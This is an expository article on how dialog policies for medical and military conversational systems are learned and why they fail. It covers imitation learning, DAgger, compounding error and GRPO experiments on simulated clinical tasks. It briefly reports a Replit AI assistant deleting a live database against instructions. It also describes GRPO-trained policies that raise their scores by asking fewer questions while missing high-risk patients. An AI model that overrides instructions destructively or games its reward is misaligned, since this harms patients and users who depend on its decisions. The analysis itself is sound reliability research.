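# Controllability and reliability of learned dialog policies in medical and military use

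## What a dialog policy is and how it is learned

A dialog policy is the part of a conversational system that decides whether to ask a question, give an answer, refer the person to someone else, or stop. Any system that converses to get something done has one, whether it books tables, takes patients' histories or records casualty reports that arrive by radio. Designers of early systems wrote the policy as rules. Today's language models learn it in training, so there are no written rules to look up. The lack of written rules hardly matters for booking a table, but a wrong decision in a clinic or a military unit can kill someone. In those settings, it is important to know how often a learned policy fails and whether designers can limit what it does.

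### One complaint, four steps

The classic design is a pipeline of modules, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (Gao, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) describes each one. For example, a 58-year-old man might write to a triage service that his chest has felt tight since breakfast.

A language-understanding module turns his sentence into structured data showing that he is reporting a symptom, that the symptom is chest tightness and that it began this morning. A state tracker adds these facts to the dialog state, which is the system's record of what he has said and what it has established so far. The record might now hold his age, the symptom and its onset, with blanks for whether the pain spreads, whether he is short of breath and which medicines he takes. The policy reads this record and picks an action, such as requesting a missing fact, sending him to emergency care,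 giving advice or closing the conversation. If the policy chooses to request whether the pain spreads, a generation module turns that request into a question about whether he feels the pain in his arm, neck or jaw.

Only the policy, the third step, decides whether the man gets another question or an ambulance. The understanding module can misinterpret what he says, and an incorrect record usually leads to a bad action. The pipeline also logs the state and the action at each turn, so if he comes to harm, an investigator can tell whether the system recorded what he said incorrectly or recorded it correctly and chose a bad action.

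### The decision process

Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices made in sequence. Levin and Pieraccini first applied it to dialog in 1997, according to the history in Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give its five parts:

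- S, the set of dialog states the system can be in.
- A, the set of actions it can take.
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition model: the probability that the conversation moves to state s′ after the system takes action a in state s. In practice this is mostly a description of what the patient does next.
- R(s, a), the reward: a number that scores the turn.
- γ, the discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

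The policy is a distribution over actions given a state, written π(a | s). For the man with chest tightness, π might put a probability of 0.70 on asking whether the pain spreads, 0.25 on emergency referral and 0.05 on everything else. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

The return of a conversation is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on to the last turn. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Because the sum covers the whole conversation, a question that brings no immediate reward can still be the best action if the answer leads to a good decision four turns later.

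Designers choose the reward, and this formalism does not guarantee that it measures what the patient needs. Frampton and Lemon found that most of the systems they surveyed based the reward on a mixture of task completion and dialog length, with weights set "in a fairly ad hoc manner".

The model also assumes that the system knows the state, which in conversation it does not. *Conversational Agents* (2022), a review of the field, lists what stays uncertain: the user's goal, what the user just said, and the dialog history itself. Engineers therefore extend the model to a partially observable process. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) sets it out for speech. The system receives an observation o, such as a speech recognizer's ranked guesses, and an observation model P(o | s) gives the probability of that observation in each possible state. In place of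 one state the system holds a belief b, a probability for every state, and revises it after each turn:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.3 that the man's pain spreads to his arm, and asks him over a bad line. The recognizer reports "yes" for 90 percent of callers who mean yes and for 20 percent of those who mean no. If it reports "yes" this time, the new belief is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. A policy that uses only the transcript would treat the matter as settled, while one that uses the belief can ask again. However, Frampton and Lemon judged in 2009 that nobody could compute optimal policies of this kind for dialogs of realistic size, and they confined their survey to the simpler model.

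In medicine, mishearing is the smaller part of the problem. The patient's disease is also part of the state, and even a perfect transcript would not reveal it. The system in *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains on published rare-disease cases. Its policy receives the findings released so far and a list of currently available actions, while the diagnosis and any findings it has not yet asked for stay hidden. The policy conditions on the record of the consultation so far and does not compute a table of beliefs, so anything it has inferred about the patient is held inside the network.

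### Three ways to obtain a policy

Developers can write a dialog policy by hand, train it on recorded human conversations, or train it by reinforcement learning against a simulated user (Jhunjhunwala, Bryant and Shah, 2020, *Multi-Action Dialog Policy Learning with Interactive Human Teaching*).

A handwritten rule for the chest-pain case could refer patients to emergency care if they report chest tightness and either breathlessness or spreading pain. Anyone can read the rule, and changing it changes the system's behavior in exactly the cases it covers. However, Ni, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* that the flow of a rule-based dialog is fixed in advance, which limits the system to situations its designer foresaw. Frampton and Lemon add that a designer can spend a lot of time anticipating users and still have no way of knowing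 whether the result is the best design possible.

Imitation learning trains a policy on example conversations. Each turn supplies a state and the action a human expert took in it, and training makes the policy more likely to choose that action. The examples often come from "Wizard of Oz" sessions, in which a hidden person plays the system. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. Imitation learning is quick and needs no reward, but it gives the policy little guidance in states that the examples never reached. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues show a conversation in which a policy trained on 4,000 human dialogs asks a user for the location of a hotel, is told that the area does not matter, and asks for the location again.

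Online reinforcement learning runs the policy in conversations, scores the results, and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The policy has to try actions to learn their value, and many of those actions will be unreasonable, so real users are poorly suited to training it. Training with real patients would also raise ethical objections. Most training therefore uses a user simulator, a program that plays the user or the patient.

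Kwan and colleagues distinguish two traditional designs for user simulators. An agenda-based simulator draws a random goal, hidden from the system, and follows fixed rules to work through a stack of things to say and find out. A data-driven simulator is a model trained on human conversations to produce the next user turn. Either can hold thousands of conversations overnight. Early simulators were crude. Frampton and Lemon describe one that Levin and colleagues used in 2000 to train a flight-information policy, with probabilities based partly on data and partly on intuition. The policy explored 111 states and converged, but it still asked callers to narrow their search when one flight, or none, was left.

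Language models have since taken over the role of the patient. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, gives a model a written case and instructions on how to behave. One case is a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips who began taking the blood-pressure drug lisinopril two weeks earlier. The simulator must withhold the drug's name unless the doctor asks for it specifically. In the training conversation printed in the paper, the policy first rules out trouble breathing, later asks which pill she takes, and correctly diagnoses swelling caused by lisinopril. Testing is needed to show how closely such simulated patients resemble real ones.

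The weakness of reinforcement learning is that the reward carries little information. A score at the end of a twenty-turn consultation does not show which question produced it, so the policy needs many conversations to learn which questions raise the score.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Developers usually train a policy by imitation first, to make it competent, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes this approach for a telephone service at Cambridge that recommended restaurants from a set of about 150.

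Their policy was a small neural network with 32 hidden units and roughly 2,600 weights. It took the belief state as input and chose one of five dialog acts (request, offer, confirm, select, bye), what to ask about, and which details to offer. In the first phase, they used a corpus of 720 dialogs, two thirds for training and the rest for validation and testing. These dialogs were between callers and an existing automatic system, so the network was trained to imitate that system.

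For the second phase they set the return of each dialog at 20 points for success minus one point per turn. A success in six turns thus earns 14, and a failure after ten turns earns −10. The learning rule, a policy gradient, estimates how the expected return changes with the network's weights θ by averaging this quantity over the sampled turns:

∇θ log π(a | s; θ) · R

Here R is the return from that turn onward. The first factor gives the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and R scales the step in that direction. So actions that preceded high returns become more frequent.

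Su and colleagues ran the reinforcement phase twice, each time starting from the imitation policy. In the first run, training on 6,000 dialogs with a simulated user raised the success rate by 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on how much noise they injected. The gains were generally largest at high error rates, the conditions least like the training corpus. There, the policy had learned to double-check what the user wanted. The second run used 200 dialogs with paid human callers. In a test of 110 dialogs, the success rate was 94.5 percent (standard error 2.2) for imitation alone and 98.2 percent (standard error 1.2) after reinforcement. Callers' quality ratings rose only slightly, from 3.97 to 4.04 out of 5.

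The result with human callers is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because they correspond to about six failed calls versus two. The gap is roughly 1.5 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The simulation is better evidence that reinforcement learning helped, though only with simulated callers.

The two-stage training used for the restaurant service is now applied to medical consultations. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 medical dialogs and then trains it against a simulated patient with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several complete conversations about one case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on consultations written by two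 other language models, then ran 256 rounds of reinforcement with 144 simulated consultations each, or nearly 37,000 in total, compared with Su's 200 dialogs with people. The reinforcement stage raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.4 points, to 37.1 percent on 2,500 difficult cases. How to split a fixed budget between the two stages is still an open question, which Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) study experimentally in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

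### When one model does all four steps

Su's network could choose among 5 × 4 × 2⁶ = 1,280 combinations of outputs, many of them meaningless, and an engineer could print the full list. Language models gradually did away with the list. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) merged the modules into one network that wrote the belief state, then the action as a short code, then the reply, all in a single sequence, so an engineer could still read the decision.

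Most current systems skip the intermediate codes. The model reads the conversation and writes the next message. *Doctor-R1* (2025) defines the action as the doctor's whole utterance, and *SocialRL* (2026) defines it as tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, grouped into utterances. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives the corresponding formula. For a task x, the probability that the policy assigns to its own side of a conversation τ is

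π(τ | x) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) = ∏ₖ π(yₖ | x, y₍<ₖ₎)

The first product runs over turns and the second over tokens, with each token conditioned on everything before it. Mathematically, this is still a policy, and the same reinforcement learning methods apply. But the network explicitly chooses only the next token.

Suppose a language model's reply to the man with the tight chest is "That sounds uncomfortable. Have you eaten anything heavy?" The reply contains a decision to pursue indigestion and not to refer him yet. No log entry records either choice, so an investigator has to infer them from the wording. A rule that forbids an action is also harder to write, because false reassurance can be phrased in endless ways.

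Some control over end-to-end systems now seems possible, though Kwan and colleagues wrote that the systems' "black box structure gives us no interpretation and controls". In the system of Liévin and colleagues, the policy converses freely but has to submit its urgency rating, diagnosis and treatment plan through separate structured commands, which a program can check. Designers can also use separate modules again. *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for comparing designs, includes versions in which language models handle understanding and wording while an ordinary program controls the order of the steps. The choice of the next question is harder to control. *Latent-IM* (2026) attempts this with a controller that reads a speech model's internal activity, selects a conversational move and steers the model toward it. The resulting replies made the correct move 46.9 percent of the time, against 34.4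 percent for the unmodified model. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 46.6 percent, so steering made the move explicit and selectable without lowering accuracy, but that accuracy is still far below what a clinic would want.

### Controllability and reliability

Controllability is how far designers can specify, restrict and predictably change what the policy does. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. A pipeline with a readable state and a list of actions meets the first requirement almost by design, but it is difficult to meet with a language model that generates replies directly from the conversation.

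Reliability is the probability that one conversation, run once under stated conditions, ends without a defined failure. This adapts the general engineering definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The definition here specifies a single run because a patient in an emergency cannot repeat the conversation until it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm together. Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, so a triage system that always fails scores a perfect 1, although it is unreliable in the sense used here.

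Measured reliability also depends heavily on what counts as failure. Liévin and colleagues tested their trained policy on 200 simulated patients designed to be difficult, some of whom played down their symptoms. The policy reached a good list of possible diagnoses in 88.0 percent of cases. It underestimated the urgency in 4.5 percent and missed a critical screening question in 43.5 percent. Its reliability is therefore 88.0, 95.5 or 56.5 percent, depending on which type of failure a hospital counts.

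A policy can be controllable but unreliable. For example, a hospital can control a handwritten script that refers every patient who reports chest pain, because staff can read the script and any rule they add takes effect in every later conversation. But if a woman having a heart attack reports nausea and an aching jaw instead, the script advises her to see a dentist, and it will repeat that error in every similar case until somebody notices.

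A policy can also be reliable without being controllable. Suppose a language model has referred the right patients in thousands of realistic test conversations, and the hospital now wants it to ask about blood thinners before giving any advice. Staff add a sentence to its instructions. The model usually complies, but nobody can predict in which conversations it won't, or whether the new sentence has changed its other decisions, since the tests used the old instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case from outside medicine, in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

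## Why copying example conversations leaves gaps

Imitation usually comes before reinforcement learning, so the policy begins reinforcement learning without whatever the example conversations lack. Collecting more conversations of the same kind does not always fill the gap.

### The imitation objective

Given the recorded states s and the expert's actions a, imitation learning looks for the network weights θ that maximize

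Σ log π(a | s; θ)

over all the recorded turns. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that turn adds −0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds −4.6. With a language model, each token of the expert's message contributes its own term.

The gradient of this sum is the expression that Su and colleagues used for reinforcement in the restaurant service, but without the return R. This is equivalent to giving every recorded turn a return of 1, so the consequences of an action have no effect. Suppose a nurse asked the man with the tight chest whether his pain spread, and the policy gives that question a probability of 0.6. The sum is the same whether the other 0.4 is on a question about breathlessness, which is nearly as good, or on advice to take an antacid, which might kill him.

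The sum also leaves out every state that the experts never reached.

### From one wrong question to many

Suppose the nurses in the training set nearly always asked early on whether the pain spread, and the policy usually does too. This time it responds to the word "breakfast" by asking the man what he ate, and he says he had bacon and eggs.

The patient has now mentioned a tight chest and a fatty meal, but nothing about his arm, jaw or breathing. The nurses seldom had a record like that at this point, and when they did, the patient probably had indigestion. So the policy does what they did with those patients and asks whether he gets heartburn. He says he sometimes does. That makes the record look even more like indigestion, so the policy recommends an antacid and closes the conversation. The policy copied the nurses badly only when it asked about breakfast, and after that it fairly imitated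 what a nurse would do in the most similar recorded case.

This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2018) points out that expert transcripts contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, because good human agents rarely make them. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a further source of drift in language models, which take their own earlier messages as part of the input for the next one.

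### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the conversation's length. Let T be the number of turns, let each turn cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert, averaged over the states the expert reaches. The policy's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

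T²ε

For a conversation of 20 turns and an error of 1 percent, that is 400 × 0.01 = 4, out of a possible 20.

The square arises because ε is an average over turns. If all of the error falls on the first turn, the policy gets the opening wrong in 20 percent of conversations. If a wrong opening spoils all 20 turns, the expected number of spoiled turns is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the error is spread evenly, the worst case is 2.1 spoiled turns, found by multiplying the 1 percent chance of going wrong at each turn by the number of turns that remain and adding the results. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also quotes a formula from Kääriäinen for a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With 20 items and a 1 percent error rate, the learner gets 1.86 items wrong on average, compared with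 0.2 if it were given the correct previous item each time.

The same paper gives a better bound for a policy whose error is low in the states that it reaches itself:

uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right away. If the expert can repair any mistake with one extra turn, u is 1 and the bound is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

The comparison between 4 and 0.2 makes the second method look slightly better than it is. It assumes the same 1 percent error in both settings, although the learner's own conversations contain more unusual states, where 1 percent is harder to achieve. It also assumes that mistakes can be repaired. A nurse who takes over after the question about breakfast can still ask about the man's arm. But if the policy has already told him to go back to bed and he has hung up, u is close to 20 and the bound is back to about 4.

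### Correcting the learner's own conversations

To get low error in the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's conversations.
2. Let that policy hold conversations. In early rounds the expert may take some of the turns, so that the conversations don't all collapse.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in every state that came up.
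4. Add these pairs to the training set, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

In the chest-pain case, a nurse would read the exchange about bacon and eggs and write "ask whether the pain spreads" beside it. The next policy would then have an example of how to recover.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the resulting policies has an excess cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the collected states. Because of that constant, the 0.2 is not a guarantee for any actual system. The method also requires a lot of expert work. Correcting 500 consultations of 20 turns each takes 10,000 clinical judgments, many of them about conversations that no competent clinician would have ended up in.

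### When the quadratic growth disappears

For over a decade the usual reading of these results was that copying fixed transcripts is inherently worse than DAgger for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often wrong. They analyzed the log objective given above, where the older analysis had simply counted wrong actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall against the expert is at most

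8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of example conversations, R is the largest total reward a conversation can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among. T does not appear. If a consultation simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 and length does not matter. If every turn can cost up to 1, R equals T and the growth is linear.

This is consistent with the earlier bound. A 1 percent error per turn can mean that 20 percent of conversations depart from the expert somewhere, and 20 percent of a maximum loss of 20 is again 4. Foster and colleagues proved that the 20 percent shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the conversations are. Under their assumptions, DAgger has no general advantage.

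The assumptions are that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every turn. Language models meet the third assumption, but clinicians violate the first, since two good nurses will ask the same patient different questions. Foster and colleagues showed that when experts vary and every turn is scored, the number of conversations needed can grow with T² again, and that live corrections do not help in general. In their experiments, error showed no meaningful rise with length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did rise on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings need a more complicated expert.

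Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no candidate policy matches the expert, ordinary next-token training can produce a policy that does worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows with sequence length. No objective that sums a loss over steps can avoid this, including those used with live corrections. Other estimators avoid it in theory but are impractical to compute.

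Experts also make slips, and live correction helps a lot when they do. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume an expert whose action is random noise some fraction of the time, and study how much data a learner needs to match that expert without the noise. If the learner has only fixed transcripts, the number it needs grows exponentially with conversation length once the noise exceeds roughly one slip per conversation. Intuitively, this is because longer transcripts are less likely to be free of slips. At 10 percent noise, about 12 percent of 20-step transcripts contain no slip, compared with about 1 in 38,000 100-step transcripts. If the learner can query the same noisy expert about states the learner itself reaches, the data needed grows only polynomially. On modular addition and school mathematics problems, their version of live correction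 clearly beat plain copying when the expert was noisy, and performed about as well when the expert was not.

Real consultations break several of these assumptions at once, so we can't predict from theory alone how bad the drift will be. The closest recent measurements come from language models that fix software bugs over many turns. Lauffer and colleagues found that their student model drifted further from the expert as a task went on. They let the student start, had an expert model take over at a random turn, and then trained only on the expert's turns from runs that ended in working code. The resulting model solved 13 to 14 percent more tasks, in relative terms, than one trained on the expert's runs alone.

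Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a method closer to the original algorithm. A larger model labeled every turn, and the student took over more of the turns as training went on. The smaller of their two students solved 27.3 percent of 466 tasks, against 22.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and the larger solved 29.8 percent against 23.4. The first gap is about one and a half standard errors and the second a little over two. They also measured how far the smaller student diverged from its teacher in states the student had reached. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as continued training on expert transcripts made the student a worse copy of its teacher in those states. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The mechanism doesn't depend on whether the student is working on code or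 talking to a patient, though the two tasks differ in many ways.

### Teaching a movie-booking system

Researchers had applied the same remedy to conversational systems years earlier. Liu and colleagues built a system for booking movie tickets and trained it in three stages.

In the first stage, the system learned only by imitating 100,000 example dialogs. A program and a simulated user generated these dialogs, and people reworded the users' lines. On a fixed test set, the system recorded the user's whole goal (film, theater, date, time and number of tickets) correctly 84.57 percent of the time. When it held conversations itself with a simulated user who used phrasings not found in the training data, accuracy fell to 50.51 percent.

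In the second stage, the system held conversations while a teacher corrected its record of the user's goal after every turn. The corrected dialogs were then added to the training set. After 500 of these sessions, accuracy had risen back to 67.47 percent. The third stage used reinforcement learning, in which the system earned 15 points for a completed booking and lost one point per turn.

Reinforcement learning from scratch still failed nearly always after 10,000 simulated dialogs. Imitation alone did poorly, and adding reinforcement improved it steadily. Runs with 500 or 1,000 teaching sessions between imitation and reinforcement did better than the run without them. The run without teaching had the shortest successful dialogs, but only because it completed the easy requests and failed the hard ones. Crowd workers who read 100 dialogs from each stage rated the system's turns at 3.99 out of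 5 after imitation, 4.38 after 1,000 teaching sessions and 4.60 after reinforcement.

This is decent evidence that corrections on a system's own dialogs are useful, but weaker evidence for compounding error. The wording and the states changed at the same time, so the fall from 84.57 to 50.51 percent can't be attributed to the states alone. The teacher also corrected the system's record of what the user wanted, not its choice of what to do next. The system held its training conversations with a simulator, despite the word "human" in the paper's title.

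### Learning from weak demonstrators

DAgger needs an expert available during training, and the resulting policy is no better than that expert. Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen (2020), in *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations*, tried to train a policy with much less expert help. In their task, the system helped a simulated user plan a trip around a city, choosing from 300 possible actions. Handwritten rules completed every dialog. A classifier trained to copy human agents completed 61 percent, even though it picked the human's exact action in only 21.5 percent of test turns. Presumably several actions are often acceptable, so agreement with transcripts is a poor predictor of whether a policy will complete the dialog.

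They then used such classifiers as demonstrators for reinforcement learning. The learner starts with a memory full of the demonstrator's dialogs and is penalized whenever its preferred action differs from what the demonstrator would allow. It also receives rewards, so it can depart from a bad demonstrator's choices. The strongest demonstrator was the 61 percent classifier. A weaker one predicted only whether the next turn should inform, request or do something else. The weakest used no labels and judged whether a reply seemed to fit the user's last sentence.

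As they went along, the researchers also tried retraining the demonstrators on their own successful dialogs. The table shows the percentage of dialogs that the final learner completed.

| Demonstrator | Same task | Same task, adapted | Other tasks | Other tasks, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | 91.7 | 92.5 | not tried | not tried |
| Inform or request | 85.0 | 92.9 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
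| No labels | 86.8 | 91.0 | 26.6 | 68.9 |

"Other tasks" means that the demonstrator learned from conversations about subjects such as films and flights. The exact-action classifier reached 61 percent without reinforcement, but a learner trained with reinforcement reached 91.7 percent when the classifier was its demonstrator. So poor examples can be a good starting point if the learner also gets separate feedback on how the conversation turned out.

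In the adaptation step, Gordon-Hall and colleagues treated every action in a successful dialog as correct. That assumption is much safer for hotels than for patients, because a triage conversation can end with the right referral even if the policy never asked about blood thinners. Lauffer and colleagues found a similar problem with software. Training a student model on its own successful runs sometimes made it much worse, because those runs contained long loops of nearly identical actions.

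### Rare emergencies hardly move the average

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 recorded consultations of 20 turns each, or two million turns, and 100 of the patients have an emergency, with one decisive turn in each of their consultations. A policy that gives the correct referral a probability of only 0.01 on those turns has a log loss of 4.6 on each, or 460 in total. Averaged over two million turns, that is 0.00023 per turn. A slight change in how well the policy predicts greetings could hide it. A policy that missed all 100 emergencies and got everything else right would have an accuracy of 99.995 percent.

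A large network may still learn the rare cases, because the loss on each one is high. But the average loss would be about the same whether or not it learned them. The next section describes an experiment in which researchers removed all high-risk examples from the training data.

The guarantees above have the same weakness. Ross and colleagues' bounds cap the penalty for any turn at 1, so a missed heart attack counts as much as a wasted question. Raising R in Foster and colleagues' formula makes the missed heart attack count for more, but if it is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted question, the same guarantee requires 1,000 times as many conversations.

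Developers can give emergencies more weight in training or collect more examples of them, but only if they know which cases to look for. Staging conversations provides more examples, and researchers trained an army robot on staged dialogs, as a later section describes. But staged conversations cover only the emergencies that someone thought to include.

### Actions without reasons

Transcripts can leave out information that the expert used. Suppose a man with a tight chest phones a nurse. She hears him speak in long, easy sentences, so she doesn't ask whether he is short of breath. The transcript shows only that she skipped the question. A policy trained on many such transcripts learns that nurses often skip it, and then skips it with a man who is typing because he is too breathless to talk. Rohatgi and colleagues list this kind of privileged information among the reasons a learner may be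 unable to match its expert. A larger network would not help, because what the nurse heard is not in the data.

Even when a transcript contains everything the expert knew, it can fit more than one rule. Suppose every patient the nurses referred immediately had spreading pain and was over 50. A policy that refers patients based on age and one that refers them based on spreading pain would score the same on those consultations, so the training objective does not distinguish between them. But if a 35-year-old reports pain spreading to his jaw, only the second policy would refer him immediately.

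DAgger-style corrections partly address both problems. A nurse who labels the policy's text conversations sees only what the policy saw, so her labels don't depend on a voice it can't hear. The policy's own conversations may also include the 35-year-old, and her label for him would rule out the age rule. But each label records only an action, so if the hospital later wants to change when the policy refers people, its staff have thousands of example referrals and no statement of the rule behind them.

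## How reinforcement learning can raise the score and worsen the decisions

Unlike imitation learning, reinforcement learning takes outcomes into account, but a reward gives designers only indirect control over the policy. They choose how to score a conversation, and training finds a procedure that scores well, including which questions to ask, in what order, and when to stop.

Suppose a hospital scores its triage policy on whether it sends each patient to the right place, with a small penalty per question to keep the questioning short. The staff want a policy that asks only the few questions that matter. Training could instead produce one that asks a man with a tight chest a single question and books him a routine appointment, because that is all most people who write to the service need.

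### How GRPO uses the score

The most detailed evidence of this problem comes from policies trained with GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy holds a group of complete conversations about the same case. They differ because the policy samples its words at random.
2. A program or another model gives each conversation a single score, r.
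3. The score is converted into an advantage, Â = (r − the group's average) / (the group's standard deviation).
4. Every token the policy wrote in that conversation gets the same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

Two restraints keep the policy from changing too much in one update or drifting too far from a reference copy. Apart from these restraints, the gradient is the one Su and colleagues used for restaurant calls, with the advantage in place of the return. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well a conversation is likely to go. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by instead comparing each conversation with the others in its group.

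To see what the fourth step does, suppose that emergency care for the man with the tight chest scores 0.95, a routine appointment scores 0.20, and each question subtracts 0.03. The policy holds eight conversations with him.

| Conversations | What happens | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One question, then a routine appointment | 0.17 | −0.57 |
| 1 | Four useful questions, then emergency care | 0.83 | +1.95 |
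| 1 | The same four questions and four useless ones, then emergency care | 0.71 | +1.49 |

In the last conversation, a question about breakfast gets the same +1.49 as the question about whether the pain spreads. In the six short conversations, the policy may have asked the right first question, but training discourages that question because of the appointment that followed. Over thousands of conversations these errors partly cancel, since useless questions lower the score a little. But the policy learns only from the conversations it holds, and it may rarely ask four good questions in one of them and then act on the answers.

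Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose all eight conversations end in a routine appointment, seven of them after one question and one after none. The seven score 0.17 and the other scores 0.20, which gives the conversation without questions an advantage of +2.65. Training therefore reinforces skipping one question more strongly than it reinforced finding out, in the first group, that the man needed emergency care.

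### Three simulated clinical tasks

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied what GRPO does to a policy's questions. They built three simulated tasks that are simple enough for a computer to work out the best possible policy:

- **Medication refills.** The policy can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function or dehydration, before it approves, changes, denies or escalates a request for a blood-pressure drug or a painkiller.
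- **Diagnostics.** A patient has chest or abdominal pain. There are 18 findings and five possible decisions, and only a combination of several findings justifies emergency treatment.
- **Dosing.** The policy chooses between no blood thinner, a reduced dose and a full dose, after asking about up to six findings that bear on the risks of clotting and bleeding.

Each patient has a hidden condition and a fixed set of yes-or-no findings, and the policy sees none of the findings at the start. On each turn it either asks about one finding or commits to a decision, which ends the conversation. The score is

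R = U(μ, a) − 0.03n

where μ is the hidden condition, a is the decision, n is the number of questions, and U is a table of values that Murphy and Saenz wrote. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

Because the researchers also specified the probability of every condition and finding, they could compute the best policy exactly. This policy accounts for how each possible answer would change the best decision, and stops when no remaining question would improve the decision enough to justify asking it.

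The model was MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model from Google. For each task, it was trained on 300 simulated cases in groups of eight conversations, for 60 updates. It was then tested on 60 new cases, with 12 conversations per case.

### Higher scores from fewer questions

On the diagnostics task, GRPO with this reward raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs, but the score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The policy asked 2.5 questions per conversation before training and 1.8 afterwards, while the best possible policy asks about 3.9.

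Asking 0.7 fewer questions raised the score by about 0.02 points, so roughly 60 percent of the improvement came from asking less. The score on high-risk cases dropped by 0.062, but they made up only 2 of the 60 test cases, so this lowered the overall score by only 0.002.

One of the two was a patient with abdominal pain who needed emergency treatment. The best policy asks about four findings and orders the treatment, scoring 0.83. A policy trained with GRPO asked one question and admitted the patient to the hospital in 6 of its 12 attempts, which scored 0.17. Admission is a middle option that does reasonably well on common cases, so a policy can rely on it without identifying the patients in danger.

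A policy that fully maximized this reward would ask more questions than the untrained model did, so the reward itself does not explain the worse decisions. Training raised the score but moved the policy further from the best procedure, probably because dropping a question adds 0.03 to the score in nearly every conversation, whereas emergency treatment raises the score only for a few patients, and only if the policy has learned to recognize them.

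The drop in questions is the most reliable of these results, since it is about six times the standard deviation between runs. The rise in the overall score is only slightly larger than that standard deviation. The high-risk result comes from two patients, and Murphy and Saenz treat it as an illustration of a failure, not an estimate of its frequency. The patients are also unrealistic because they always answer correctly, and no clinicians validated the values in U. The experiment shows that GRPO can shorten a consultation in a harmful way, but it can't show how often this would happen with larger models or real patients.

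### After good examples and biased ones

Murphy and Saenz also tried GRPO on a policy that had already learned a careful procedure by imitation. On the refill task, they first fine-tuned the model on 800 good example conversations. The score on high-risk cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195, but the policy now asked 2.8 questions on average, many of them to patients with nothing wrong, and its overall score fell from 0.386 to 0.318.

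GRPO raised the overall score to 0.431, but it also cut the average number of questions to 1.3 and the high-risk score to 0.032, well below that of the untrained model. For all seven high-risk patients, at least one of the 12 attempts still came close to the best possible score, but a real patient would get only one attempt. Although this was a single training run, the result is worrying for the usual practice of imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning removed the caution that the model had learned through imitation.

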